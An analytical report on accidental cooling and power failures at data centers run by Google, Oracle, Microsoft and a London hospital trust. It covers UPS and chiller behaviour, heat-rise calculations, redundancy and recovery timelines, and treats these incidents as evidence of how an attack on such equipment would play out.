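# Accidental Cooling and Power Failures at Cloud Data Centers as Evidence of What an Attack Would Do

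## How data centers stay powered and cool

A data center is a building that houses servers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing capacity in these buildings, and many online services run on it. Servers need uninterrupted electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so every data center depends on two chains of equipment, one bringing power in and the other carrying heat out. Accidents sometimes break one of these chains, and the operator may then publish a report saying when each system failed, what was damaged, and how long recovery took.

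Such reports offer indirect evidence of what would happen if somebody disrupted the same equipment on purpose. There is little direct evidence. Operators publish little about attacks on power and cooling, and not much about ordinary failures either. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, a study for the data center advisory firm Uptime Institute, note that many outages stay confidential. They rate the accuracy of public reports as poor and get their best site-level data under non-disclosure agreements. A detailed account by the operator's own engineers is better than most public material, though the operator still chooses what to include.

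Six accidents have enough public documentation to analyze: London in July 2022, Sydney in August 2023, Singapore in October 2023, Northern Virginia in May 2026, the Netherlands in July 2026, and London again in October 2026. Two other events, an accident in Daejeon, South Korea, and a military attack in the Gulf, left equipment beyond repair.

Accidents can serve as evidence of what an attack would do because, once a pump has stopped, the room heats up at the same rate whether a fault, a mistake or a saboteur stopped it. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which the US standards agency NIST wrote for people who run industrial equipment, lists hostile governments and malicious insiders alongside natural disasters and human error as threats to the same systems. An attacker might also choose the timing or interfere with the repair, and accidents are a much weaker guide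 to the effects of those actions.

### From the grid to the servers

Electricity reaches a data center over one or more utility feeds, which are power lines from the public grid. Transformers lower the voltage in stages, typically from 110,000 volts or more to a few hundred. Circuit breakers cut the current when it rises dangerously, and staff or control systems also use them to choose which path the power takes. Just before the servers, the power passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which uses batteries or a flywheel to keep them running if grid power fails, until generators start. The servers are in rooms called data halls, each with its own share of the building's power and cooling. A large building has several data halls.

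The UPS evens out brief drops in grid voltage, called dips or sags, that can make equipment switch off. It also supplies power when the grid fails, until the diesel generators take over. A generator typically needs 10 to 15 seconds to start and accept its full load, while the batteries last for minutes. Google Cloud's (2026) report on the London power failure that October gives a battery life of about five minutes at the site. Before the batteries run out, the control system has to detect the loss of voltage, start the diesels, synchronize their alternating currents and move the whole site onto them. The servers can then run for as long as there is fuel, but if the switch to diesel fails, they all lose power within minutes.

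Many power problems arise in this handover. Donnellan and colleagues asked 129 operators that had suffered major power-related outages to name up to three of the most common causes. UPS failures were named by 39%, failures of the switch that transfers the load between sources by 34%, and generator failures by 28%. A second Uptime study, *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), found that power was the main cause of 56% of operators' most recent serious incidents, up from 45% a year earlier. Only 85 operators answered that question, so the rise may well be noise.

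### From the servers to the outdoors

Fans inside the servers draw in cool air at the front and blow hot air out at the back. The hot air passes over coils of cold water, which absorbs the heat, and large fans send the cooled air back to the servers. Pumps move the warmed water to chillers, machines that cool it much as a refrigerator would. The chillers pass the heat outdoors, often through a second water loop and a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries heat away. Some sites instead blow filtered outside air through the halls, and some run liquid over metal plates on the hottest chips. In all of these designs, heat has to pass through every step to leave the building. A working chiller can't cool the halls if the pumps have stopped, and very hot weather slows the release of heat outdoors for all the chillers at once.

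Data halls usually overheat because the cooling stops while the servers stay on. *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a 2013 white paper by Lin, Zhang and VanGilder for the equipment maker Schneider Electric, explains that the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) typically feeds the servers but not the fans, pumps and chillers. The cooling equipment has to wait for the generators to start, and sometimes has no backup at all. Putting chillers on batteries is expensive because they draw so much power.

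Chillers are also slow to restart. A typical chiller's controls tolerate a loss of power shorter than a quarter of one cycle of alternating current, about five milliseconds. After a longer loss, the chiller has to restart, and to protect itself it first checks its control board, compressor, oil and water. Lin and colleagues put the full restart at 10 to 15 minutes for a standard chiller and 4 to 5 for the fastest. A voltage dip lasting a fraction of a second, too short to affect servers behind a UPS, can therefore leave a hall without cooling for 15 minutes, or far longer if some chillers fail to restart.

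Two kinds of control equipment run all this machinery. A PLC, or programmable logic controller, is a small industrial computer that operates equipment such as breakers, pumps and generators. A building management system (NIST's term is building automation system) collects temperatures and alarms from across the building and adjusts fans, valves and the cooling plant's target temperatures. Both work through control loops. A sensor measures something, such as the voltage on a feed or the temperature of a room. A controller compares the reading with a target and sends a command to an actuator, the valve, breaker or motor that does the physical work. A wrong reading or a wrong rule can therefore stop equipment that is working properly. Staff can often take over by hand if they get there in time.

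### How fast a hall heats up

How much time they have follows from a simple balance:

rate of temperature rise = (heat output − heat removed) / heat capacity

Heat capacity is the energy it takes to warm the contents of the room by one degree. When cooling stops completely, the temperature rises at a rate equal to the heat output divided by the heat capacity.

In a hall with 1 megawatt of servers and 2,000 cubic metres of air, the air weighs about 2,400 kilograms, at about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre. Warming a kilogram of air by 1 °C takes about 1,000 joules, so warming all of it by 1 °C takes about 2.4 million joules. The servers give off 1 million joules a second, so without cooling the air would warm by about 0.4 °C a second, or 25 °C a minute. Starting from 22 °C, it would pass 32 °C in under half a minute. That is the upper limit that the engineering society ASHRAE allows for air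 entering a common class of server.

Real halls warm far more slowly, mainly because the air is the smallest part of what has to heat up. Lin and colleagues assume that a full rack (the cabinet that holds the servers) weighs 545 kilograms. If the megawatt is spread across 100 racks, they weigh about 55 tonnes in total. Metal absorbs roughly 500 joules per kilogram for each degree it warms, so the racks can absorb 27 million joules per degree, eleven times as much as the air. If the racks and air warmed together, the temperature would rise by 2 °C a minute instead of 25. In practice the racks lag somewhat behind the air, because heat takes time to soak into metal, concrete and water, so the air temperature climbs steeply at first and then more slowly. Lin and colleagues consider an initial rise of 5 °C a minute or more quite possible.

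Their worked example has 400 kilowatts of servers in a room of 2,880 cubic metres. The generators start after one minute and power the fans and pumps, which circulate the cold water still in the pipes, but the chiller needs 12 minutes to restart. In the simulation, the air peaks at 41 °C and stays above the limit until about 17 minutes after the power failed. With a chiller that restarts in five minutes, the peak is 37 °C. A tank of cold water can also keep the room within the limit until the chiller restarts. They calculate that a 400-kilowatt load needs 4.9 cubic metres of water, and that three times the load needs more than five times as much.

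Tradat, Puvvadi and colleagues measured the warming in a 2018 experiment at Binghamton University in New York State. They ran 242 servers at full load, drawing 88 kilowatts, in a laboratory of 215 square metres and switched off the cooling unit's fan. With the doors of the server aisle closed, the air entering the servers took about 46 minutes to warm from around 15 °C to nearly 32 °C. In a second run they opened the doors five minutes into the failure, and the same rise took about 25 minutes because the servers now drew warm air from the room instead of the cool air left under the raised floor. If the laboratory's air alone had absorbed the heat, it would have warmed that much in roughly three minutes, assuming a ceiling three metres high.

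The laboratory's racks drew only 5.5 kilowatts each, however, while the typical rack in the July survey by Donnellan and colleagues now averages more than 11. With the same mass of metal absorbing more heat, the typical rack would overheat sooner after cooling failed.

The other two reasons for slower warming sit in the top half of the fraction. Cooling seldom fails completely. If four chillers out of five keep working in a fully loaded hall, only a fifth of the heat is left over and the temperature climbs at a fifth of the speed. Operators can also shed load, meaning that they switch off some of the work so that the servers give off less heat. Google did this in London in July 2022, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022): it stopped many of the cheap virtual machines that it rents out on condition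 that it may end them at short notice. (A virtual machine is a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer.)

If neither is enough, the last resort is a protective shutdown, which means switching servers off, by hand or automatically, before heat damages them. This causes an outage to prevent a worse one. The timing depends partly on which temperature sensors the operator relies on. In the Binghamton experiment, the sensors built into the servers gave about a third less time than separate sensors in front of them, because hot air was leaking back inside the case of one server model.

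The same balance governs how the hall cools after the repair. The cooling plant has to remove both the heat the servers are producing and the heat stored in the racks and walls. Lin and colleagues point out that a plant whose capacity exactly matched the servers' heat output could never bring a hot hall back to its old temperature unless the operator kept some of the servers off.

### Spare equipment and shared causes

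The main defence against all of this is redundancy, or spare capacity. N+1 means one more unit than needed, such as five chillers where four are enough. 2N means two complete sets, such as two utility feeds that can each carry the whole site. In the July survey, 44% of operators mostly used 2N for their power equipment and 40% mostly used N+1.

Redundancy works well against independent failures. If each of two pumps has a 1% chance of being out of action on a given day, and they fail independently, both are out on one day in 10,000. Adding an event that disables both on one day in 1,000 makes the double failure about eleven times as common, and a third pump exposed to the same event would hardly help. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause, such as weather, a shared pipe or shared software, disables several supposedly independent units together. In London in July 2022, several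 redundant cooling systems failed together in extreme heat. In London in October 2026, the site had an active programmable logic controller (PLC) and a standby, but Google Cloud found that both ran identical logic, so the same error kept both from starting the generators.

Cloud companies therefore also protect against the failure of a whole building by using availability zones. An availability zone is one or more data centers meant to fail independently of the other zones in the same cloud region. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, the zones of a region lie up to about 100 kilometres apart and do not share generators or cooling equipment. Microsoft similarly describes a zone as a group of physically separate data centers, built so that a power or network failure in one zone leaves the others working. When a zone goes down, its customers rely on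 failover, which moves work from failed equipment to equipment that still runs. Failover requires an up-to-date copy of the data somewhere else and enough idle servers to take the work. Customers who paid for only one zone have to wait until it is working again.

### The parts of an outage

Published outage lengths are hard to compare because operators start and stop the clock at different moments. Four intervals get around this.

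| Interval | Begins when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to shutdown | cooling or power fails | the servers go off |
| Repair time | cooling or power fails | it is working again |
| Restoration time | cooling or power is working again | most customer services work again |
| Long tail | most customer services work again | the last machines and customers are back |

The first two overlap because servers usually shut down while the repair is still under way. Google Cloud divided its July 2022 outage in nearly the same way, with separate durations for the cooling system, the cloud services and the long tail. But it counted the cooling failure from when engineers powered the servers down, three and a half hours after the first alert, so its published figure is three and a half hours shorter than the repair time in the table.

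The length of each interval depends on different things. The time from failure to shutdown depends on how quickly heat builds up when cooling fails, and on battery life when power fails. When the batteries run out, the servers stop abruptly with data half written, which can lengthen the later intervals. Repair time depends on finding the fault and on having the people and parts to fix it. Restoration consists mostly of checking the storage systems for damage and then starting services in a safe order, because many of them need others to be running first. The long tail is the period when a few machines or customers stay down after most services are back. In London in 2022, about 0.6% of the affected zone's virtual machines stayed down into this period because Google's records of what should be running where contradicted one another and engineers had to reconcile them by hand.

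## London, July 2022: Google and Oracle lose cooling in a heatwave

On 19 July 2022 the temperature at Heathrow Airport passed 40 °C, a record for the United Kingdom. That afternoon Google and Oracle each lost cooling at a London data center, and some of the equipment at each site shut down. A hospital trust in the same city lost both of its own data centers. Google had most of its services working by the next afternoon and Oracle's outage lasted about as long, but the hospitals took about six weeks to recover.

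Hot weather strains the last step of cooling, in which machines release the building's heat into the outdoor air. Bizo (2022), in *Extreme heat stress-tests European data centers*, explains that compressors, pumps and fans have to work harder as the air gets hotter, which makes failures more likely. Most of Europe's data centers were built before the record temperatures of 2019, so the heat of July 2022 came close to or exceeded what their designers had allowed for. Bizo thinks most still avoided a major incident because few run at full load, which left them with spare cooling capacity. Cloud companies tend to run their servers harder and have less spare capacity.

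### Google's afternoon

The failure was in one of the data centers that make up europe-west2-a, one of three availability zones in Google's London region. Google Cloud published a preliminary report two days later and a final one on 29 July. Both use Californian time, eight hours behind London, so the times here are converted. According to the final report, an alert about two cooling systems went out at 14:33, and at 15:02 engineers began looking for ways to keep the building running.

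At 16:06 Google stopped 42% of the region's preemptible virtual machines, the cheap ones it may stop at short notice. It wanted to reduce the heat in the first zone and make room in the other two for work that would have to move there. Only stopping machines inside the hot building could ease the load on its cooling, and Google didn't say how many of those it stopped. At 18:05, about three and a half hours after the alert, engineers decided to power down the building's servers, and two minutes later all its virtual machines were off. Google published no temperatures, so outsiders can't work out how long the earlier measure delayed the shutdown. Google later promised to look for ways to gradually reduce the heat in a single data center, to make a full shutdown less likely.

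The building held about 35% of the zone's virtual machines (1,275 out of 3,509, according to one entry in the report). About 38% of the zone's virtual disks, which store data for customers' machines, became unavailable. Nearly two thirds of the zone kept running in other buildings.

Google's two reports disagree on several times.

| Event (London time, 19 July unless stated) | Preliminary report | Final report |
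|---|---|---|
| Cooling starts to fail | 12:30 | no time given |
| Google's official start of the incident | 14:33 | 14:33 |
| Engineers respond | 14:40 | 15:02 |
| Servers go off | 17:04 | 18:05 |
| Cooling works again | 23:28 | 22:13 |
| Most services work again | 12:28 on 20 July | 12:28 on 20 July |
| Google closes the incident | 05:20 on 21 July | 05:20 on 21 July |

The later report is more careful, but it may not be right in every detail. The virtual disks became unavailable at 17:13, which fits the shutdown time in the preliminary report better than the one in the final report. Engineers may have turned off storage before the rest. Both times for the end of the cooling failure could be correct if there was enough cooling to start some servers at 22:13 but full cooling returned only at 23:28.

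The most important difference between the preliminary and final reports is when the cooling began to fail. The preliminary report puts this two hours before the official start. The final report leaves this out, though it lists errors in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, from 12:40. (That time could be a misprint, because Google blames the errors on measures it took later.) If the earlier start is right, the servers ran on weakened cooling for at least four and a half hours before they went off. A hall that lost all its cooling would have only minutes, but Google called this failure partial in the preliminary report, which would explain the slow pace. The London timings are therefore a fair guide to the loss of two chillers on a very hot day, but not to the loss of every chiller at once.

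### Fourteen hours to restart

Engineers got the cooling working at 22:13, 4 hours and 8 minutes after the power-down. The repair took 7 hours and 40 minutes from the first alert, or about 11 hours on the preliminary figures. Restoration took another 14 hours and 15 minutes.

Google spent the first six of those hours starting the underlying systems in a safe order, and most virtual machines began to return only at 04:18 on 20 July. About 96% of the disks had recovered without help by 04:30, and engineers worked on the others until 11:10. Google allowed preemptible machines back into the zone at 05:27, once most of the ordinary ones were running, and counted its cloud services as restored at 12:28.

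Google closed the incident at 05:20 on 21 July, reporting "all services restored". But according to the detailed entries, engineers were still reconciling records for the last virtual machines until 10:32 that morning, and dealing with stuck deletion requests until 23:50. A backlog in Dataproc, a service for processing large data sets, lasted until 00:45 on 22 July. Counting from the power-down, it took 10 hours for most virtual machines to begin to return, 18 for the services to be restored, 35 for Google to close the incident, and nearly 55 for the Dataproc backlog to clear. The 18-hour figure is the best one to compare with other outages, because most customers could work again by then.

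### How one building's failure reached the whole region

Google's regional services keep copies of customers' data in several zones so that losing one zone does no harm. Several of these services failed too, mainly because Google's engineers made a routing mistake at the start of the incident. They meant to steer internal traffic away from the damaged zone but steered it away from all three. For some files, the storage service then could not reach any copy, including the intact ones in the two zones where disks and cooling still worked. Google corrected the routing at 20:35.

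An old rule for placing data made the outage worse. Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service, puts each file in at least two separate clusters of storage servers, and software chooses clusters that should not fail together. London still had an older version of this software, which treated clusters as independent even though three of them depended on the same data center. As a result, a small number of files had both copies in clusters that went offline.

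Google's response was disrupting customers across the region while the servers in the hot building were still running. Between 15:18 and 16:54, about 14% of attempts to read files stored in the region failed, and 24% of customer projects there had errors. One way of connecting to Firestore, a database for apps, was completely unavailable from 15:15 to 17:55. These failures began about 45 minutes after the first alert and nearly three hours before the power-down.

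Google's explanation is incomplete because it does not say how much each of the two causes contributed to the disruption of each service. File reads recovered at 16:54, nearly four hours before anyone corrected the routing. Jobs stuck in Dataflow, another data-processing service, came free at 20:38, three minutes after the correction, as one would expect if the routing had been holding them up.

Failover also went wrong for some customers who had paid for it. The Cloud SQL database service offers a version that should switch to another zone when its own zone fails, but 31% of these databases running mainly in the affected zone failed to switch and stayed down for longer. About 8% of the region's replicated disks, which keep a second copy in another zone, did not detect the fault until engineers intervened, and the engineers finished at around 19:50. As a side effect of Google's emergency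 measures, 48% of customers could not create new disks in the two healthy zones from 18:23 to 19:36, just after the power-down, when many of them would have wanted to rebuild there.

A saboteur who disabled the same two chillers on the same day would probably have caused the same regional outage, even without planning to, because the wider damage came from the operator's software and from decisions its staff made under pressure. For the same reason, the effects of an attack are hard to predict from the equipment alone. Google promised to repair and retest its failover software and to audit cooling equipment worldwide.

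### What Oracle disclosed

Oracle's public account consists of a few status messages, which survive mostly as quotations in the press. In its last message, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Google and Oracle data centres hit by issues*, Oracle said that two cooler units had failed when they had to run above their design limits. The temperature then rose, and some of the computing equipment shut down to protect itself. Some virtual machines recovered on their own, and engineers restarted the others by hand. At the time of the message, the failure still affected part of Oracle's integration service, which connects customers' applications to one another. SiliconANGLE's *Google and Oracle suffer outages in UK from record-breaking heatwave* (2022) adds that the failure disrupted networking, computing and two kinds of storage.

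The length of the outage is uncertain. IT Brew's *Google and Oracle's London data centers fry in heat wave* (2022) puts it at 22 hours, from 13:00 until 11:00 the next day. Computer Weekly's *UK heatwave sparks cooling system meltdown* gives a similar start but an end by 04:00, and the trade publication DCD puts the start at around 17:00. According to SiliconANGLE, Oracle was already describing services as restored at 22:28 on the first evening, while it was still working to lower the temperature. If the outage started at 13:00, it lasted between 9 and 22 hours.

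Oracle did not give the share of machines that went down, any temperature, or separate times for the cooling repair and the restart. DCD noted that it had not disclosed where the data center was either. The most useful detail is that two units failed, since Google's preliminary report also named two chillers. Two failures are too many for a site with one spare unit, and in that heat the remaining units would have had little extra capacity. Neither company disclosed how many units it had in total.

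### The hospitals

Far more is known about the third failure, because it happened to a public body that had promised to publish its findings. Guy's and St Thomas', the NHS trust that runs two large hospitals in central London and a children's hospital, released a long review the following January (Guy's and St Thomas', 2023). The trust ran 371 IT systems from two data centers of its own, one at each main hospital, which were less than two miles apart and served as each other's backup.

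At Guy's Hospital, staff received the first high-temperature alert, at 26 °C, at 11:29. The cooling equipment dated from 2006 and, according to the company that serviced it, was designed for outdoor temperatures of 32 °C. As the outdoor units heated up, the pressure inside them rose until safety switches turned them off. The first unit stopped at 12:18, and safety switches tripped 17 more times within 40 minutes. Staff began to shut equipment down at 13:34. By 14:16 the room had reached 50.3 °C, an average rise of about 1 °C every seven minutes since the first alert. Lin and colleagues consider a much faster rise, 5 °C a minute, possible after a total loss of cooling. The rise at Guy's was presumably slower because the units failed one after another and some restarted between trips.

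At St Thomas' Hospital the cooling weakened but never stopped. The room peaked at 36.2 °C, below the equipment's 40 °C limit, but disks in the main storage system began to fail at 14:22, and more failed through the afternoon and evening. Staff had been planning to move services from Guy's to St Thomas', and now had nowhere to move them. The storage system had been in use since 2015 or 2016 and was near the end of its life. The air in the room was also very dry, which makes damage from static electricity more likely. The reviewers could not tell how much of the failure was due to age, dryness or heat.

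The two rooms suggest that temperature alone is a poor predictor of damage. The room at Guy's reached 50 °C, lost some network components, and was operational again by 09:15 the next morning, while the room at St Thomas' stayed 14 °C cooler but lost its main storage.

The reviewers found that hosing the outdoor units with cold water earlier could have prevented the failure. Staff at St Thomas' had planned to do that, but a hose connector was broken. Nobody at Guy's had prepared, and staff lost time looking for a water supply on the roof. A request for £195,000 to replace the cooling at Guy's had been waiting for approval since March.

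### Why the hospitals took six weeks

Both rooms were back at normal temperatures by 17:20, about five hours after the first cooling unit tripped, so the trust had its cooling back sooner than Google did. Its IT systems took about six weeks, roughly 200 times as long. The emergency department's system began to come back on 24 July and electronic prescribing returned on 29 July, but most functions were not available until the end of August. When the trust closed the incident on 21 September, some systems and data were still unavailable.

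The most obvious difference from Google is physical damage. Google's disks mostly recovered by themselves as soon as they had power and cooling. The disks at St Thomas' worked in groups of 20 to 22, each of which could survive the loss of two, and more disks failed while staff were trying to rebuild the groups. The trust counted 750 affected servers, 145 of them physically damaged. It no longer had enough storage to restore its systems, and the manufacturer, NetApp, needed about four weeks to find, import and test replacement equipment. A temporary purchase allowed some work to continue in the meantime.

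The trust also had no working site left. Software had been copying servers continuously between its two data centers. When both failed together, the software left some of the copies in a state that neither the trust nor its contractor could fix, and staff had to extract the files by hand. Google, by contrast, still had two whole zones and most of a third, with its staff's tools running on them.

Staff also had to restore the 371 old systems in a particular order, and found along the way that some depended on others in ways nobody had recorded. The list giving the order was stored on one of the failed disks, along with important recovery documentation. Only a few employees understood the systems in detail, so managers decided against bringing in outside technicians, who would have had to wait for those same employees.

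It is hard to say how much each of these added, since they overlapped. The four-week wait for storage looks like the largest, and it matters most for judging an attack. An attacker who stops the cooling for a few hours may cause a day's outage if the servers shut down in time, or weeks of outage if old disks fail first. But the trust's old and complex systems make it a bad model of a modern cloud company, which keeps spare servers and has automated much of the restart.

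### Data, money and patients

An overnight backup from 18 July limited the trust's losses to, at worst, less than 24 hours of changes on eleven servers, five of which held clinical applications and data. The trust sent damaged disks to a forensic company for data recovery. It found no sign of sabotage or theft.

The trust spent an unplanned £1.4 million on technology, and NetApp donated storage worth about another £1 million. The £1.4 million does not include the cost of cancelled treatment or staff time.

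Staff switched to paper for prescriptions, test requests and notes. In the worst two weeks the trust received 64% of its usual July referrals and carried out 84% of the usual outpatient appointments, 71% of planned surgical admissions and 68% of diagnostic tests. It sent some emergency patients, including those needing heart surgery or transplants, to other hospitals. By the end of September staff had reported 166 safety incidents linked to the outage. They classed 145 as causing no harm, 20 as low harm and one as moderate harm. In the moderate case, a pancreas transplant could not go ahead because staff could not get blood results quickly enough to monitor the patient safely. The organ went unused, though the patient later had a successful transplant. Reviewers examined two deaths and found no connection to the outage. These figures may be somewhat low, since staff reported fewer incidents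 of every kind while the systems were down, and the harm review was still open when the trust published them.

On 4 August, while the trust was still recovering, criminals hit Advanced, a software supplier to the health service, in an unrelated ransomware attack. Two medical record systems that the trust used stayed down until early December, much longer than the heat had kept most of the others offline. IT staff also had to spend time checking that the attack had not spread to the trust's own equipment.

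When auditors for Guy's and St Thomas' looked at the main risk registers of several other NHS organisations, all of them listed cyber security as the top IT risk, and none mentioned extreme temperatures or the loss of cooling. By July 2023, according to the minutes in *Board of Directors Meeting* (2023), the trust was well on the way to carrying out most of the 29 recommendations from its review. *Can your IT contracts handle the heat?*, a note by the law firm Pinsent Masons written after a later heatwave, reports that servers overheated at several English trusts, which declared critical incidents.

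### What the two cloud companies left out

Neither Google nor Oracle disclosed exactly what broke. Google's preliminary report named two chiller failures, but its final report mentioned only "cooling systems" and promised further analysis. Oracle cited only the design limits of its cooling equipment. The fault might have been a tripped safety switch, as at Guy's, which staff can reset once the machine cools down, or a broken compressor. The difference matters for an attack because a chiller that has shut down to prevent damage can be brought back much sooner than one that has broken. Both companies restored cooling within a day, so probably neither had to wait for a new chiller.

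Both companies also said little about damage to servers. Google Cloud wrote that it had powered down the building partly to avoid damaging machines, but didn't say whether any had already failed. In an early message, quoted in W.Media's *Can Data Centres Take the Heat?*, Oracle described switching equipment off to prevent "additional hardware failures", which implies that there had been some. Oracle changed the phrase to "uncontrolled hardware failures" in a later version, which appears in TechRadar's *Oracle and Google data centres taken down by UK heatwave*. Neither company had anything to add when Computer Weekly asked for comment. Without figures for failed servers, outsiders can't tell how much of Google's 14 hours of restoration went on restarting healthy machines and how much, if any, on replacing failed ones.

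## Sydney, August 2023: A voltage dip stops Microsoft's chillers

On 30 August 2023, during an evening thunderstorm in Sydney, the grid voltage at a Microsoft data center campus briefly dropped. The servers kept running, but the chillers stopped and many did not restart. Less than three hours later, Microsoft shut down two data halls. Customers of Azure, its cloud business, lost storage, databases and virtual machines, and parts of Microsoft 365 and Power Platform also failed. The two halls had lost most of their cooling within moments, in winter, whereas the cooling in London had failed gradually on an afternoon of record heat.

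Microsoft published a preliminary review on 2 September and a final one on 21 September, according to *Operational Incident beginning 20:40 on Wed 30 Aug 2023* (2023), a timeline kept by Global-Roam, a software company that lost service. Microsoft also answered questions in a recorded session. DatacenterDynamics' *Staffing levels* quotes the final review and the session at length. Times are in UTC, as Microsoft gave them. Sydney is ten hours ahead, so the trouble began at 18:41 local time.

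### From the dip to the shutdown

Lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles (29 kilometres) from the affected availability zone, and at 08:41 the voltage dipped. (Microsoft first told customers of a surge at about 08:30, which it later corrected.) The dip stopped chillers at several data centers on the campus. Michael Hughes, who runs Microsoft's data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, said in the recorded session that 20 chillers were in a fault state and that there were three dips, though the written review describes one. Some of the chillers restarted automatically, but 13 did not.

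Mixed results like these are normal. According to the US government laboratory PNNL, motors in commercial buildings may run through a dip, switch off or stall, depending on how deep the dip is and how long it lasts. When the voltage recovers, some restart immediately, some wait a few minutes and some stay stalled.

Two adjacent data halls shared seven chillers, five of them running and two on standby. The halls needed at least four, so any three could have failed without harm. But the dip stopped all five running chillers and only one standby unit started, which left the halls with one working chiller.

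A chiller needs water flowing through it before its compressor can start, so it first signals its pump to run. According to Microsoft's preliminary review, none of the pumps for the five chillers received that signal. Microsoft asked the manufacturer to find out why and has since changed the software that manages the chillers. Hughes said the chillers should have restarted automatically.

Joe Weiss, a control-system security engineer, suspected more than an equipment fault. In Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident* (2023), Weiss reasoned that a damaging voltage dip is unlikely, that five missing signals at once are extremely unlikely, and that the combination is less likely still. This reasoning treats the missing signals as five separate coincidences, but machines that run the same control software and go through the same dip can easily fail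 in the same way, so this looks like an ordinary common-cause failure. Weiss had no evidence of sabotage and wrote a week before Microsoft published its final review. More persuasively, Weiss also observed that Microsoft and the manufacturer were looking for an equipment fault, and that Microsoft had not mentioned involving any security specialists. If somebody had caused the failure deliberately, the engineers repairing it might not have known for some time.

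The consultant John Booth saw a basic design flaw and told DatacenterDynamics that the dip should have triggered the backup generators. Starting the generators would probably not have kept the chillers running, because a typical chiller switches off long before a generator can take over. Booth also recommended testing the whole site with the chillers failing, which would have been more likely to expose the missing signal.

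The automatic restart was broken, so staff had to go up to the roofs and restart the chillers by hand. They worked through the campus one data center at a time. They reached the five chillers for the two halls last, and by then the water in the pipes was too hot for those chillers to start.

At 10:30, automatic monitoring alerted Microsoft's storage and SQL database teams to failures, according to the timeline in Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023). By 11:15, staff had tried several restarts but could not get the five chillers to run stably. Some servers and network equipment had already begun to shut down automatically as the halls heated up. At 11:34, staff decided to shut down the rest remotely.

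The time from failure to shutdown was therefore 2 hours and 53 minutes, much longer than a full data hall would last with no cooling. The working standby chiller probably accounts for much of the difference. If the halls needed four chillers that evening, one would have removed about a quarter of the heat. The cold water already in the pipes would have absorbed some of the rest.

### Why hot water kept the chillers off

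Microsoft confirmed in its final review that high water temperature blocked the last five restarts. A protective control stops a chiller from starting when the incoming water is too hot, because cooling it could damage the machine. With the chillers off, the servers kept heating the water, so repeating the same restart could not have helped.

Microsoft shut down the servers to remove the source of the heat. The water then cooled enough for the chillers to start at 12:12, 38 minutes after the decision to shut down. The halls were back at normal temperatures by 13:30. The shutdown protected the hardware, as it had in London, but in Sydney it also allowed the cooling to restart.

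Switching off part of the load earlier might have kept the water below the limit and avoided the full shutdown. Microsoft came close to admitting this in its preliminary review, which said that with better information it could have moved work away and switched equipment off in a different order. It was also improving its reporting of water temperatures so that staff could make these decisions sooner. Staff who watch only the air temperature in a hall can miss the point after which the chillers won't restart.

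Similar failures have happened at other data centers. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute told DatacenterDynamics about an incident in which spare equipment failed to take over after a power problem and the water quickly became too hot for any chiller to start. On 7 February 2023, six months before the Sydney outage, a power disturbance stopped every chiller at an Azure data center in Southeast Asia, and Microsoft switched off four groups of storage servers there, according to the status message in IsDown's *Outage in Azure* (2023). ITPro Today's *Azure Outage Proves the Hard Way that Availability Zones are a Good* reported that lightning in Texas caused a voltage swell (a brief rise) in September 2018 that got past the surge protection at an Azure data center and knocked out the cooling. A voltage dip also set off Google's outage in the Netherlands in July 2026.

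### Three people, or the wrong order

Microsoft's preliminary review drew attention mainly for saying that the three-person night team on site was "insufficient to restart the chillers in a timely manner" on so large a campus. Microsoft temporarily increased the team to seven. Some Reddit and Twitter users blamed the company's recent layoffs, according to Information Age's *Microsoft outage worsened by staff shortage*.

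Microsoft revised this account in its final review and corrected the preliminary text on its status page. The three were only the staff who looked after the power and cooling equipment and could reset chillers, and other operations staff had also been on site. Microsoft also said that three would have been enough if they had restarted the chillers in order of load, starting with the buildings where the servers gave off the most heat. It has since added that order to its emergency procedure.

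Microsoft did not invent the second explanation to escape the first. According to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney*, it was already considering in its preliminary review whether to restart the chillers with the highest load first. The two explanations are also compatible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that:

- a team needs 10 minutes to restart each chiller
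- the water in the busiest building becomes too hot after 60 minutes
- the water in the other buildings becomes too hot after 150 minutes

If one team begins with the eight chillers elsewhere, it reaches the busiest building too late, after 80 minutes. If it begins with the busiest building, it restarts those five chillers in 50 minutes and the other eight by minute 130, and no building overheats. Two teams can begin with the eight chillers elsewhere and still reach the busiest building in time, because they finish those eight in 40 minutes and have another 20 minutes to restart four of the last five.

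In the example, either a better order or a second team solves the problem. Changing the order requires almost no extra resources, so it makes sense as the permanent fix. Microsoft claims that three people would have been enough, but checking this would require knowing how long each restart took and how fast the water warmed in each building. Microsoft kept the larger team as a precaution until it had changed the chiller software.

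Booth, an outside expert, said that three people is usual for a night shift but that there was too little information to tell whether seven would be enough. Davis, another outside expert, said that no rule of thumb applies and that any number would be a guess without a proper calculation for the site.

The same limit would apply after an attack that stopped chillers across a campus. Someone has to visit each machine that doesn't restart by itself, and night shifts are small because operators plan for a few faults at a time. Repair time depends on how many machines need a visit and how badly each is damaged. The repair in Sydney took three and a half hours even though no chiller seems to have needed a new part.

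### What the heat damaged

The heat damaged some of the storage hardware in the halls. According to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus when Azure went*, the incident affected seven storage clusters, five standard and two premium, the faster and more expensive kind. (Microsoft calls a storage cluster a "tenant", which some readers took to mean a customer.) Microsoft wrote that "several components" needed replacing. At 23:45, more than twelve hours after the shutdown, it told customers that staff were still replacing drives in the last affected cluster.

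Finding the damaged parts was slow. Microsoft's diagnostic software could not examine a storage server that would not start, so staff removed and reinstalled components one at a time until they found the one that was stopping it. They replaced the faulty parts, but in some servers they had to put the originals back temporarily to recover all the data. An automated system made things worse by approving outdated requests and marking some healthy servers as faulty.

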